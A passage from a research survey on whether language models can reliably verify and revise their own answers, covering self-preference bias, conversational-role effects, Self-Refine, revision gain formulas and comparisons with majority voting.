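| Nine other models | 486 of 540 | 18 of 360 | 92% | 96% |
| The verifier itself | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 58% | 60% |
| All ten | 540 of 600 | 54 of 400 | 89% | 91% |

The model verifies the pooled answers well, but when it checks its own answers, only 60% of those it accepts are correct, the same percentage as with no check.

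### Verifiers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues compared having models check their own answers with having them check answers from related and unrelated models. They used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. The nine tests included Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each verifier reasoned at length about an answer and then called it correct or incorrect.

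Among the 21 post-trained models, verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Lu and colleagues show these gains in graphs and give few exact figures. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

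Post-training raised the problem-solving accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also made both series more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced their gain from self-verification, although they became better at judging answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain so little from checking their answers because they already check their work spontaneously while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

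They also tested whether verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. For 12 of the models, they measured how similar each pair's solutions were in content and wording. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled theirs, and across families the gain fell as similarity rose. They also measured how probable the other model's text was under the verifier, adjusted for how predictable that text was to verifiers in general. This measure is close to q in the formula above, and higher values were also associated with more false acceptances.

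However, the comparison between settings isn't entirely fair. A strong model that verifies itself is checking a strong generator's outputs, whereas the figure for other families averages over many weaker generators. A strong generator leaves less room for improvement, and its mistakes may also be harder for any verifier to spot.

### The strength of the generator and the verifier

Zhou and colleagues examined this last possibility with 14 open models and GPT-4o, using each as both generator and verifier. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. They sampled 64 responses per model to each problem and defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models.

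For a fair comparison between generators, error detection was measured only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. The verifiers were much worse at rejecting the errors of strong generators than those of weak ones. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.2.

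Neither generator was the verifier itself, so a wrong answer can be very hard for a verifier to reject even when another model wrote it. Based on individual cases, Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, whereas weak ones tend to contradict themselves. Kadavath and colleagues had likewise found smaller models' samples easier to sort into right and wrong, and in the experiments in *Mind the Gap*, a fixed verifier produced smaller gains when the generator was larger.

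In self-verification, the generator is as strong as the verifier. A strong model will therefore look worse at judging its own outputs than at judging an average model's, even if authorship makes no difference. This probably explains part of the pattern that Lu and colleagues attribute to bias.

Verifiers recognised correct answers more often on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. The case studies suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong solution leads it to reject a correct candidate.

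On problems of medium difficulty, verdicts became steadily more accurate as the verifier's own ability to solve problems increased. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard knowledge questions it hardly changed.

Adding a verifier helps weaker generators most. On mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but only by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, filtering never added more than about 10 points at any difficulty level. The verifiers were mostly instruction-tuned models without extended reasoning. In additional experiments with reasoning models, Zhou and colleagues found that extended reasoning improved the verdicts, but generator strength still mattered.

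### Three explanations for accepting one's own errors

Researchers often use "self-bias" for several different things. The same missing knowledge that caused the generator's error may keep the verifier from detecting it (shared ignorance). The verifier may prefer text written in its own style, or it may stick to whatever is already in its own turns of the conversation, regardless of who wrote it (commitment to the context).

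Two changes to an experiment can separate these explanations. The first replaces the model's wrong answer with another model's version of the same mistake and leaves everything else alone. The second keeps the answer but moves it from the model's turn to the user's message or a new prompt.

| If the verifier accepts its error because of | Another model's version of the mistake | The same answer outside the model's own turn |
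|---|---|---|
| Shared ignorance | It still accepts | It still accepts |
| Preference for its own style | It accepts less often | It still accepts |
| Commitment to the context | It still accepts | It accepts less often |

Lu and colleagues' experiments rule out commitment as the cause of their result. Their verification prompt gives the model the role of a teacher and presents the solution as a "student's answer", so the model has no earlier turn of its own to stay consistent with. The experiments can't separate ignorance from style, because models that reason alike tend to make the same mistakes and also write similar solutions.

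### Ignorance or a preference for one's own style?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, come close to making the first change. They re-ran four earlier studies in which a model judges whether its own response or a second model's is better. A judge may prefer its own worse response because it is biased towards itself or because it cannot tell which response is better. To separate these explanations, they replaced the judge's response with one from a third model that was also worse than the second model's, and measured how much the judge's support for the worse response changed.

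The table gives some of their results. The first test is multiple-choice reading comprehension. The second is AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. A panel of three other models decided which response to each request was worse. The last column is the judge's support for its own worse response minus its support for another model's.

| Judge | Test | Support for its own worse response | Difference from another model's |
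|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

Most of what looked like self-preference in these cases came from the models' difficulty in telling good responses from bad ones. On the reading test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B supported another model's wrong answer more than their own. Some self-preference remained in the other cases, especially on open-ended requests, where style can matter more. On AlpacaEval, the difference also grew with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from −2.3 points at 3 billion parameters to +11.9 at 32 billion.

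Even the remaining differences may not come from style alone. Roytburg and colleagues made sure that both responses were worse than the rival's, but the two could contain different mistakes. A judge may favor its own response because it has the specific misconception that led to the mistake. The paper also describes its most prominent figure, 89.6%, both as the share of self-preference that uncertainty explains and as the share covered by results that remain significant. These descriptions conflict, so the individual comparisons are safer to rely on.

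Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied self-bias over repeated rounds of refinement. They defined it as the score a model gives its own output minus the output's true quality. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences, wrote text containing required concepts, and solved mathematics problems. In each round, a model criticised its latest output and rewrote it, and the program kept the new version only if the model scored it higher than the previous one.

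Scores for translations from Yoruba into English ranged from −25 to 0, where 0 meant a perfect translation. A human rater scored 50 outputs per model before refinement and again after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, while the human scores did not measurably improve. In one example, GPT-4 kept a contradictory claim that four rats without diabetes had developed diabetes. After two rewrites it gave the translation a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

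Bias can grow even if a judge doesn't prefer its own text. If the judge makes random errors, a program that keeps only higher-scoring versions will collect those the judge overrates. Bias also grew without any rewriting when a model chose its best translation from several samples. Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

To test the effect of style more directly, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from a separate translation system. All three models overrated the paraphrases more, or underrated them less, than the originals. The researchers attribute this mainly to a loss of quality that the models wrongly rated as an improvement. The models may have favored their own style, or they may have failed to detect new errors. Comparison with paraphrases by another model would have helped distinguish these explanations.

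### Commitment to text in the context

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error, such as the answer that 1 + 1 is 3, either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. The model then continued, and a separate model judged whether the final answer was correct. The test set contains 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level word problems with inserted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models actually made.

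The blind spot compares how often the model recovers in the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in its own turn) / (success with the error in the user's message).

A value of 0 means that it makes no difference whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's own, and 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error came from the user, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. On a test of tracking shuffled objects, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 93.1% of the time when the error came from the user and 12.7% when it was in the model's own turn.

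These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected. The error was the same in both positions, so neither a lack of knowledge nor style can explain the difference. Tsui claims only an effect of conversational role, because the models had not written the errors themselves.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better with the error in their own turn. Tsui also found that internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's own turn. Shifting the models' activity towards the pattern for a user's message made them correct more errors in their own turns.

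The experiment did not ask the models to check their answers, so it measures something slightly different from self-verification. A model that leaves an error in its own turn might still reject it if asked to judge it. The result applies most directly to errors that a model could correct while writing. It also suggests caution about asking a model to check its answer later in the same conversation. So does the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own.

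Moving the answer to a user's message helped much less with naturally occurring errors. Tsui took mistakes that small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models this way. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had enough knowledge to catch those errors, but they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have needed an explicit request to check.

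This is an important difference from the 64.5%. Inserted errors are often ones the model would not have made, so it is likely to have the knowledge needed to correct them. A model's own errors come disproportionately from questions where it lacks that knowledge. For these small models, at least, commitment to the context explains only a small part of the failure to catch real mistakes.

### Reviewing in a fresh context

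The simplest way to remove a model's commitment to its answer is to have it check the answer in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. The True/False prompt of 2022 already does this. Song (2026) tested the idea on longer work in *Cross-Context Review*. (This Song is not the lead author of *Mind the Gap*.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts (code, documents and presentation scripts), and the experimenter inserted five errors into each.

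The same model then looked for the errors in four settings: a first review in the original session, a second review in that session, a review in a fresh session, and a review in a fresh session that also contained the original instructions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the review finds.

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
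|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Fresh session with instructions | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Original session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded |
| Original session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

On average, the fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). It did clearly better in the first run and worse in the second. Song excluded one run because most of its recorded findings also appeared in the script that wrote the results files, so it was unclear where they came from. Including that run would have made the difference from a single review significant, so the evidence for the fresh session is weak.

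The inserted errors also favour the method, because they were not the model's own mistakes and the model may have known enough to catch them. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but does not change what the model knows. Even with this advantage, the method found only 27% of the errors.

### Asking separate questions about the facts

Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) also hides the draft during checking. As Lu and colleagues summarise the method, a model writes fact-checking questions about its own output, then answers them without seeing the draft, so the draft's wording can't influence the answers.

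A useful question for checking the claim that Monroe was the third president would be "When was James Monroe president?" The model may correctly answer 1817 to 1825 and recognise that this is too late for the third president. The question uses a fact that the original answer did not depend on. In the formula, this can lower the covariance between what the model finds likely and what it accepts.

Hiding the draft from the model helps less than also asking it a separate question. If the draft named Monroe as the third president and the only question is "Who was the third president?", the model may answer Monroe again for the same reason as before. A separate question about Monroe's dates does not help if the model has those wrong too. The method can make the model less likely to stick to its draft, but it reduces errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge only when the questions elicit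 something the model knows and did not use.

### Using a different model

A second model, trained differently, can catch errors that come from gaps in the first model's knowledge. Using a second model is no longer self-verification, but it shows how much of the problem comes from using the same model twice. Lu and colleagues' results favour a verifier from another model family, preferably one whose solutions look different from the generator's.

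Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. If the models had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time, but they agreed substantially more often. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

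The overlap can be just as large on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared mistakes explain only part of the low result, because weaker models also had as many votes as the best one.

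*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models also agreed more on their errors. This is in some tension with Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models make better verifiers for other families. The two results are compatible because many of the generators in Lu and colleagues' comparison were weaker than the verifier. When two equally strong models check each other, using different families may help less than the average from that comparison suggests.

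## Revising an answer after a self-check

The last claim in the usual argument is that acting on verdicts helps more than the mistaken verdicts hurt. Revision is the hardest test of this claim, because a mistaken rejection can lead the program to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### When a second attempt helps

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct answers at rate a and rejects wrong ones at rate r. The program keeps accepted answers and has the model retry rejected ones. The new attempt is correct with probability q_w if the rejected answer was wrong and q_c if it was correct. Usually q_c is higher, because a model tends to get the same questions right again.

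Accuracy rises when the first answer is wrong, the verifier rejects it and the new attempt is right. It falls when the first answer is correct, the verifier rejects it and the new attempt is wrong. The difference is

gain = (1 − p)·r·q_w − p·(1 − a)·(1 − q_c).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (a = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (r = 0.7). Suppose also that revision corrects 30% of the rejected wrong answers (q_w = 0.3) and leaves 70% of the rejected correct answers correct (q_c = 0.7). If the model is right 80% of the time, revision corrects 4.2% of all answers and spoils 2.4%, a gain of 1.8 points. If the model is right 90% of the time, revision corrects 2.1% and spoils 2.7%, a loss of 0.6 points. With these values, revision helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below 87.5%. A stronger model may also be a better verifier, however. At 90% accuracy, raising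 a to 0.95 turns the loss into a gain of about 0.8 points.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these effects in 29 open models. The recovery rate, r·q_w in the formula, is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects. The harm rate, (1 − a)·(1 − q_c), is the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong. Revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate is greater than p/(1 − p). A model that is right 90% of the time therefore benefits only if its recovery rate is more than nine times its harm rate.

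The table gives some of the results. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause consists of questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

| Model | Test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
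| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it started with far more correct answers than wrong ones. The smaller model's initial score is suspiciously low, given that Qwen-2 7B, a model of similar size, solved 76.4% of the GSM8K problems in *Mind the Gap*. Much of the smaller model's gain probably comes from this poor first attempt. A model that revised its answers at the same rates but started at 80% would lose about 8 points.

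### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularised revision as a general method. A model writes a draft. The same model then receives a prompt for specific, actionable criticism of the draft, with examples of good feedback. A third prompt, for a new version, contains the earlier drafts and criticisms. The method repeats the last two steps until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough, or for at most four rounds, and returns the latest draft. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next draft uses.

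The table shows scores before and after refinement on five of the seven tasks. For dialogue and rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, the scores are how often judges preferred each version. For the other three, they are the share of programs made faster, the share of required concepts the text included, and the share of problems solved.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
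| Reversing sentiment | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Speeding up code | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Including up to 30 concepts | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Mathematics | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The method barely improved results in mathematics because the model seldom found its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although 25% of its answers were wrong. It criticized only the other 6%, so it found fault with at most 24% of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

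A model can find an error and still fail to repair it. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. In 33% of them, the feedback misidentified the error's location, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

The large gains on the other tasks are harder to interpret because the first drafts came from weak prompts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-ran the task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts. The original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step asked the model to look for missing ones. With the original prompts, GPT-3.5 included 53.0% of the concepts before refinement and 61.1% after it. When the researchers explicitly told the model to include every concept, the first drafts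 contained 81.8%, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems in the prompts for dialogue, code and mathematics, including examples that didn't match the task.

Madaan and colleagues compared refinement with drawing more samples. People preferred the refined output to all four of ChatGPT's separate first drafts, which is a demanding comparison. But those drafts came from the same initial prompts, so this preference could partly reflect instructions that only the refined version received.

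### Revision without correct labels

Huang and colleagues then turned to reasoning, where earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which amounts to having a perfect verifier (a = 1 and r = 1). The gain is then (1 − p)·q_w, which can't be negative.

With such labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Random guessing with the same labels would have produced most of this gain. Each question has five options, and the model had up to two chances to revise, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would correct half of the errors and reach 87.9%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.5% with the labels, while random replacement would have given 91%.

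The researchers next removed the labels. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
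| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

No model improved on any test. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, because all models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, and HotpotQA had 100. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, ended with only two fewer correct answers on CommonSenseQA. The large losses are real, however. GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points in one round, so it must have changed about half of its correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a prompt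 that casts doubt on the first answer easily pushes the model to another option.

They also compared a majority vote with debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt. With nine responses per problem, debate raised this to 83.0% and voting raised it to 88.2%. Voting with only three responses reached 82.5%, almost as high as debate with nine.

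### Temperature and wording

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the losses came from running the experiments at a temperature above zero, which makes verdicts partly random, and from wording such as "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems.

They tested four models at temperature zero with three sets of prompts. In the first set, they asked the model to find problems, as Huang and colleagues had done. In the second, they asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. In the third, they avoided both words and asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate answer. The table gives percentage accuracy over six tests.

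| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

This is good evidence that wording caused much of the damage. Zhang's later experiment on BoolQ partly supports this. With the first answers held fixed, the average accuracy of 11 models fell under all five revision prompts, but it fell least under a neutral prompt. More forceful prompts led models to change correct answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to correct ones.

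Temperature explains less. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero and told them in the prompt that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect", but both models still lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues themselves found that higher temperature harmed GPT-3.5's revisions but had little effect on GPT-4's.

The gains under neutral wording are also very small, between 0.6 and 1.1 points on average. Most of GPT-3.5's gain came from a test about sports and from HotpotQA, where its score rose from 31% to 47%. On CommonSenseQA, its score rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more correct answer in 1,221 questions.

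A second experiment produced larger gains in the Qwen2.5 models, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a sign that larger models correct themselves better. But the 14B model's first answers on GSM8K were only 74.5% correct, compared with 85.2% for the 3B model. This suggests a problem with the larger model's first answers, such as their format, and fixing that problem may account for most of its 14-point gain.

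Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. Liu and colleagues answer that models sometimes get questions wrong despite having the knowledge, and that reviewing an answer gives them more reasoning to draw on. This is plausible, but the model could also be prompted to reason at the start. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning and then reasoned about its answer, its accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. Its accuracy was also 75.92% when it reasoned before its first answer.

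The reply therefore refutes the claim that revision without outside feedback must lower accuracy, but it gives much weaker evidence that revision is worth doing. On GSM8K, three calls to GPT-3.5 with neutrally worded prompts raised accuracy by only 0.3 points over the first answer. Huang and colleagues had gained 5.8 points by taking a vote among three samples, though they used a slightly older version of the model.

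### The conditions that Kamoi and colleagues identify

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and tried to reconcile the positive and negative results by examining how each study set up its comparison. A fair test gives the first answer the same care and information as the revision. Many of the positive studies did not meet this standard because they used correct labels or gave the model a weak first prompt. The survey found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. Feedback was the bottleneck, since models could usually refine an answer when given reliable criticism.

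They identify three situations in which self-correction does work. One is a task with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a program. Such checkers bring a and r close to 1. Another is large-scale fine-tuning, often on more than 100,000 examples of feedback, which goes beyond prompting an unmodified model.

The third is a task whose answers split into parts that are easier to check. Their example is a request to name some politicians born in New York, where Chain-of-Verification can ask about each politician's birthplace separately. A list also helps in terms of the gain formula, because the model can delete a wrong name without having to find a right one. If a shorter list is acceptable, the repair succeeds whenever the check does.

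Kamoi and colleagues also expect self-correction to work in tasks such as Game of 24, where one can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. But in experiments by Stechly and colleagues, self-critique lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Game of 24.

### Revision in newer models

Newer models can gain a great deal from revising their answers on tasks where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The other tests in the table come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

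| Model | SAT | Reasoning, open answers | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

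The models rarely changed a correct SAT assignment to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, but on the multiple-choice reasoning problems it changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected about 20% of its wrong answers. Across the reasoning tasks, gains were larger where two judge models rated the answers easier to verify (correlation 0.65). This supports the idea that revision is safer when answers are easy to check, though an ordinary program can check a SAT assignment instantly and without error.

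A higher score after revision doesn't always mean that the model detected its mistakes. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, although revision made 63% of its correct answers wrong and corrected 17% of its wrong ones. Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, so a model that starts at 13.5% can improve by replacing its answers almost indiscriminately.

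Strong models still have trouble revising answers that are harder to check. *RefineBench* (2025), which grades free-form answers against checklists, reports that frontier models could not effectively refine their own answers to its hard questions.

A program might avoid some of the harm by revising only the answers that look likely to benefit. Zhang trained classifiers to choose these answers from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and selective revision produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. The classifiers also need labelled examples, which an ordinary self-check does not.

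### Revision or more samples?

Even when revision beats a single answer, using the same computation to draw extra samples and take a majority vote might improve accuracy more. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts how often a further method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, and how often it does the reverse. The gain formula also applies to this case, with p as the accuracy of the vote. Voting usually raises p, so a later check has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers it could spoil.

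*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared the accuracy of each method with that of a majority vote that generated the same number of tokens, counting any tokens used for criticism. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The vote was more accurate in all 18 comparisons with methods in which a model inspects its own output. Ten of these differences were significant on their own, but only two remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons in the study.

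Majority voting over eight samples was more accurate than asking the model to pick the best sample, but the gap shrank as the models grew. On the two tests, it was 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, and only 2.0 and 1.3 points at 7 billion. At 7 billion, two rewriting methods, Self-Refine and one that forces the model to reflect and try again, were still 3.6 to 10.1 points less accurate than voting.

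The original version of the second method, Reflexion, retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so it never retried. This means a = 1 and r = 0 in the formula, so the gain is zero.

These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones may revise better. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that one to three rounds of refinement mainly helped mid-ability models. The weakest models gained almost nothing, and the strongest had little left to correct on easy tests. Even the mid-ability models' gains were small relative to the number of tokens used.

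Using verdicts to choose an answer instead of rewriting it can beat voting, but only with a lot of computation. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the cost of S solutions with V verdicts on each as

cost = S·(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. In their main experiment, a verdict could be twice as long as a solution. With 32 verdicts on each, one checked solution therefore costs as much as 65 unchecked ones.

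Checking solutions gave better results than voting on the same number of solutions, but with equal computation, voting did better until the amount of computation was large. With checking, Llama-3.1-8B needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, a difference of at most about five of the 128 test problems. Checking helped more on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. The verifier had also been trained on explanations written by GPT-4o, and models without such training needed much more computation to do equally well. A plain self-check would presumably need even more computation to match voting.

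Checking proofs step by step also takes a lot of compute. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the verifier generated an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one solution attempt. That is enough for eight more attempts, or 19 counting the tokens the verifier reads. Of the answers the verifier certified in three runs, 87.6% were correct, compared with 82.9% of those selected by agreement among eight attempts. The second figure is based on only 35 answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

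Some papers report revision methods that use less computation than voting. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide whether to try again. It averaged 1.4 to 4.8 attempts per problem, depending on the budget, and used a quarter to half as much computation as voting. This comparison favors revision, however, because the vote always drew its full number of samples, even though a vote can stop early once enough samples agree.

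*RubricRefine* (2026) gives a stronger case for repair, in tasks where a model writes code that uses software tools. The method checks the code against a list of requirements before it runs. One round of repair raised the success rate of four OpenAI models by 17 points on average, more than generating four extra candidates and scoring them against the same list. This result fits the condition that answers should split into checkable parts. If a program meets all but one requirement, repairing that part preserves the rest, while a new sample has to get everything right again.

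Majority voting also has weaknesses in reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match, so a wrong answer can win the vote more easily. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence didn't solve this. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons.

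For the newest models, drawing extra samples may not be the best alternative to revision either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided a fixed computation budget among one to ten attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one. A fair test of revision in such models would therefore also include a single attempt given the whole budget. Mirzaei's experiment could not make this comparison because it limited every call to 1,024 tokens.

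## Self-verification when the question includes an image

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the image into embeddings, lists of numbers that each describe a part of the image. A language model then reads the embeddings together with the question and generates an answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Aha Moment Revisited* that such a model generates text the same way as a text-only model, except that its input also contains the image embeddings. A self-check works as before, with the image included again in the second prompt.

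### Three sources of error

When a vision-language model answers a question about an image, its image encoder may lose a detail, such as a decimal point in small print. The language model may misread what the encoder kept, for instance by taking a number from the wrong row of a table. Or it may read the image correctly but then reason incorrectly.

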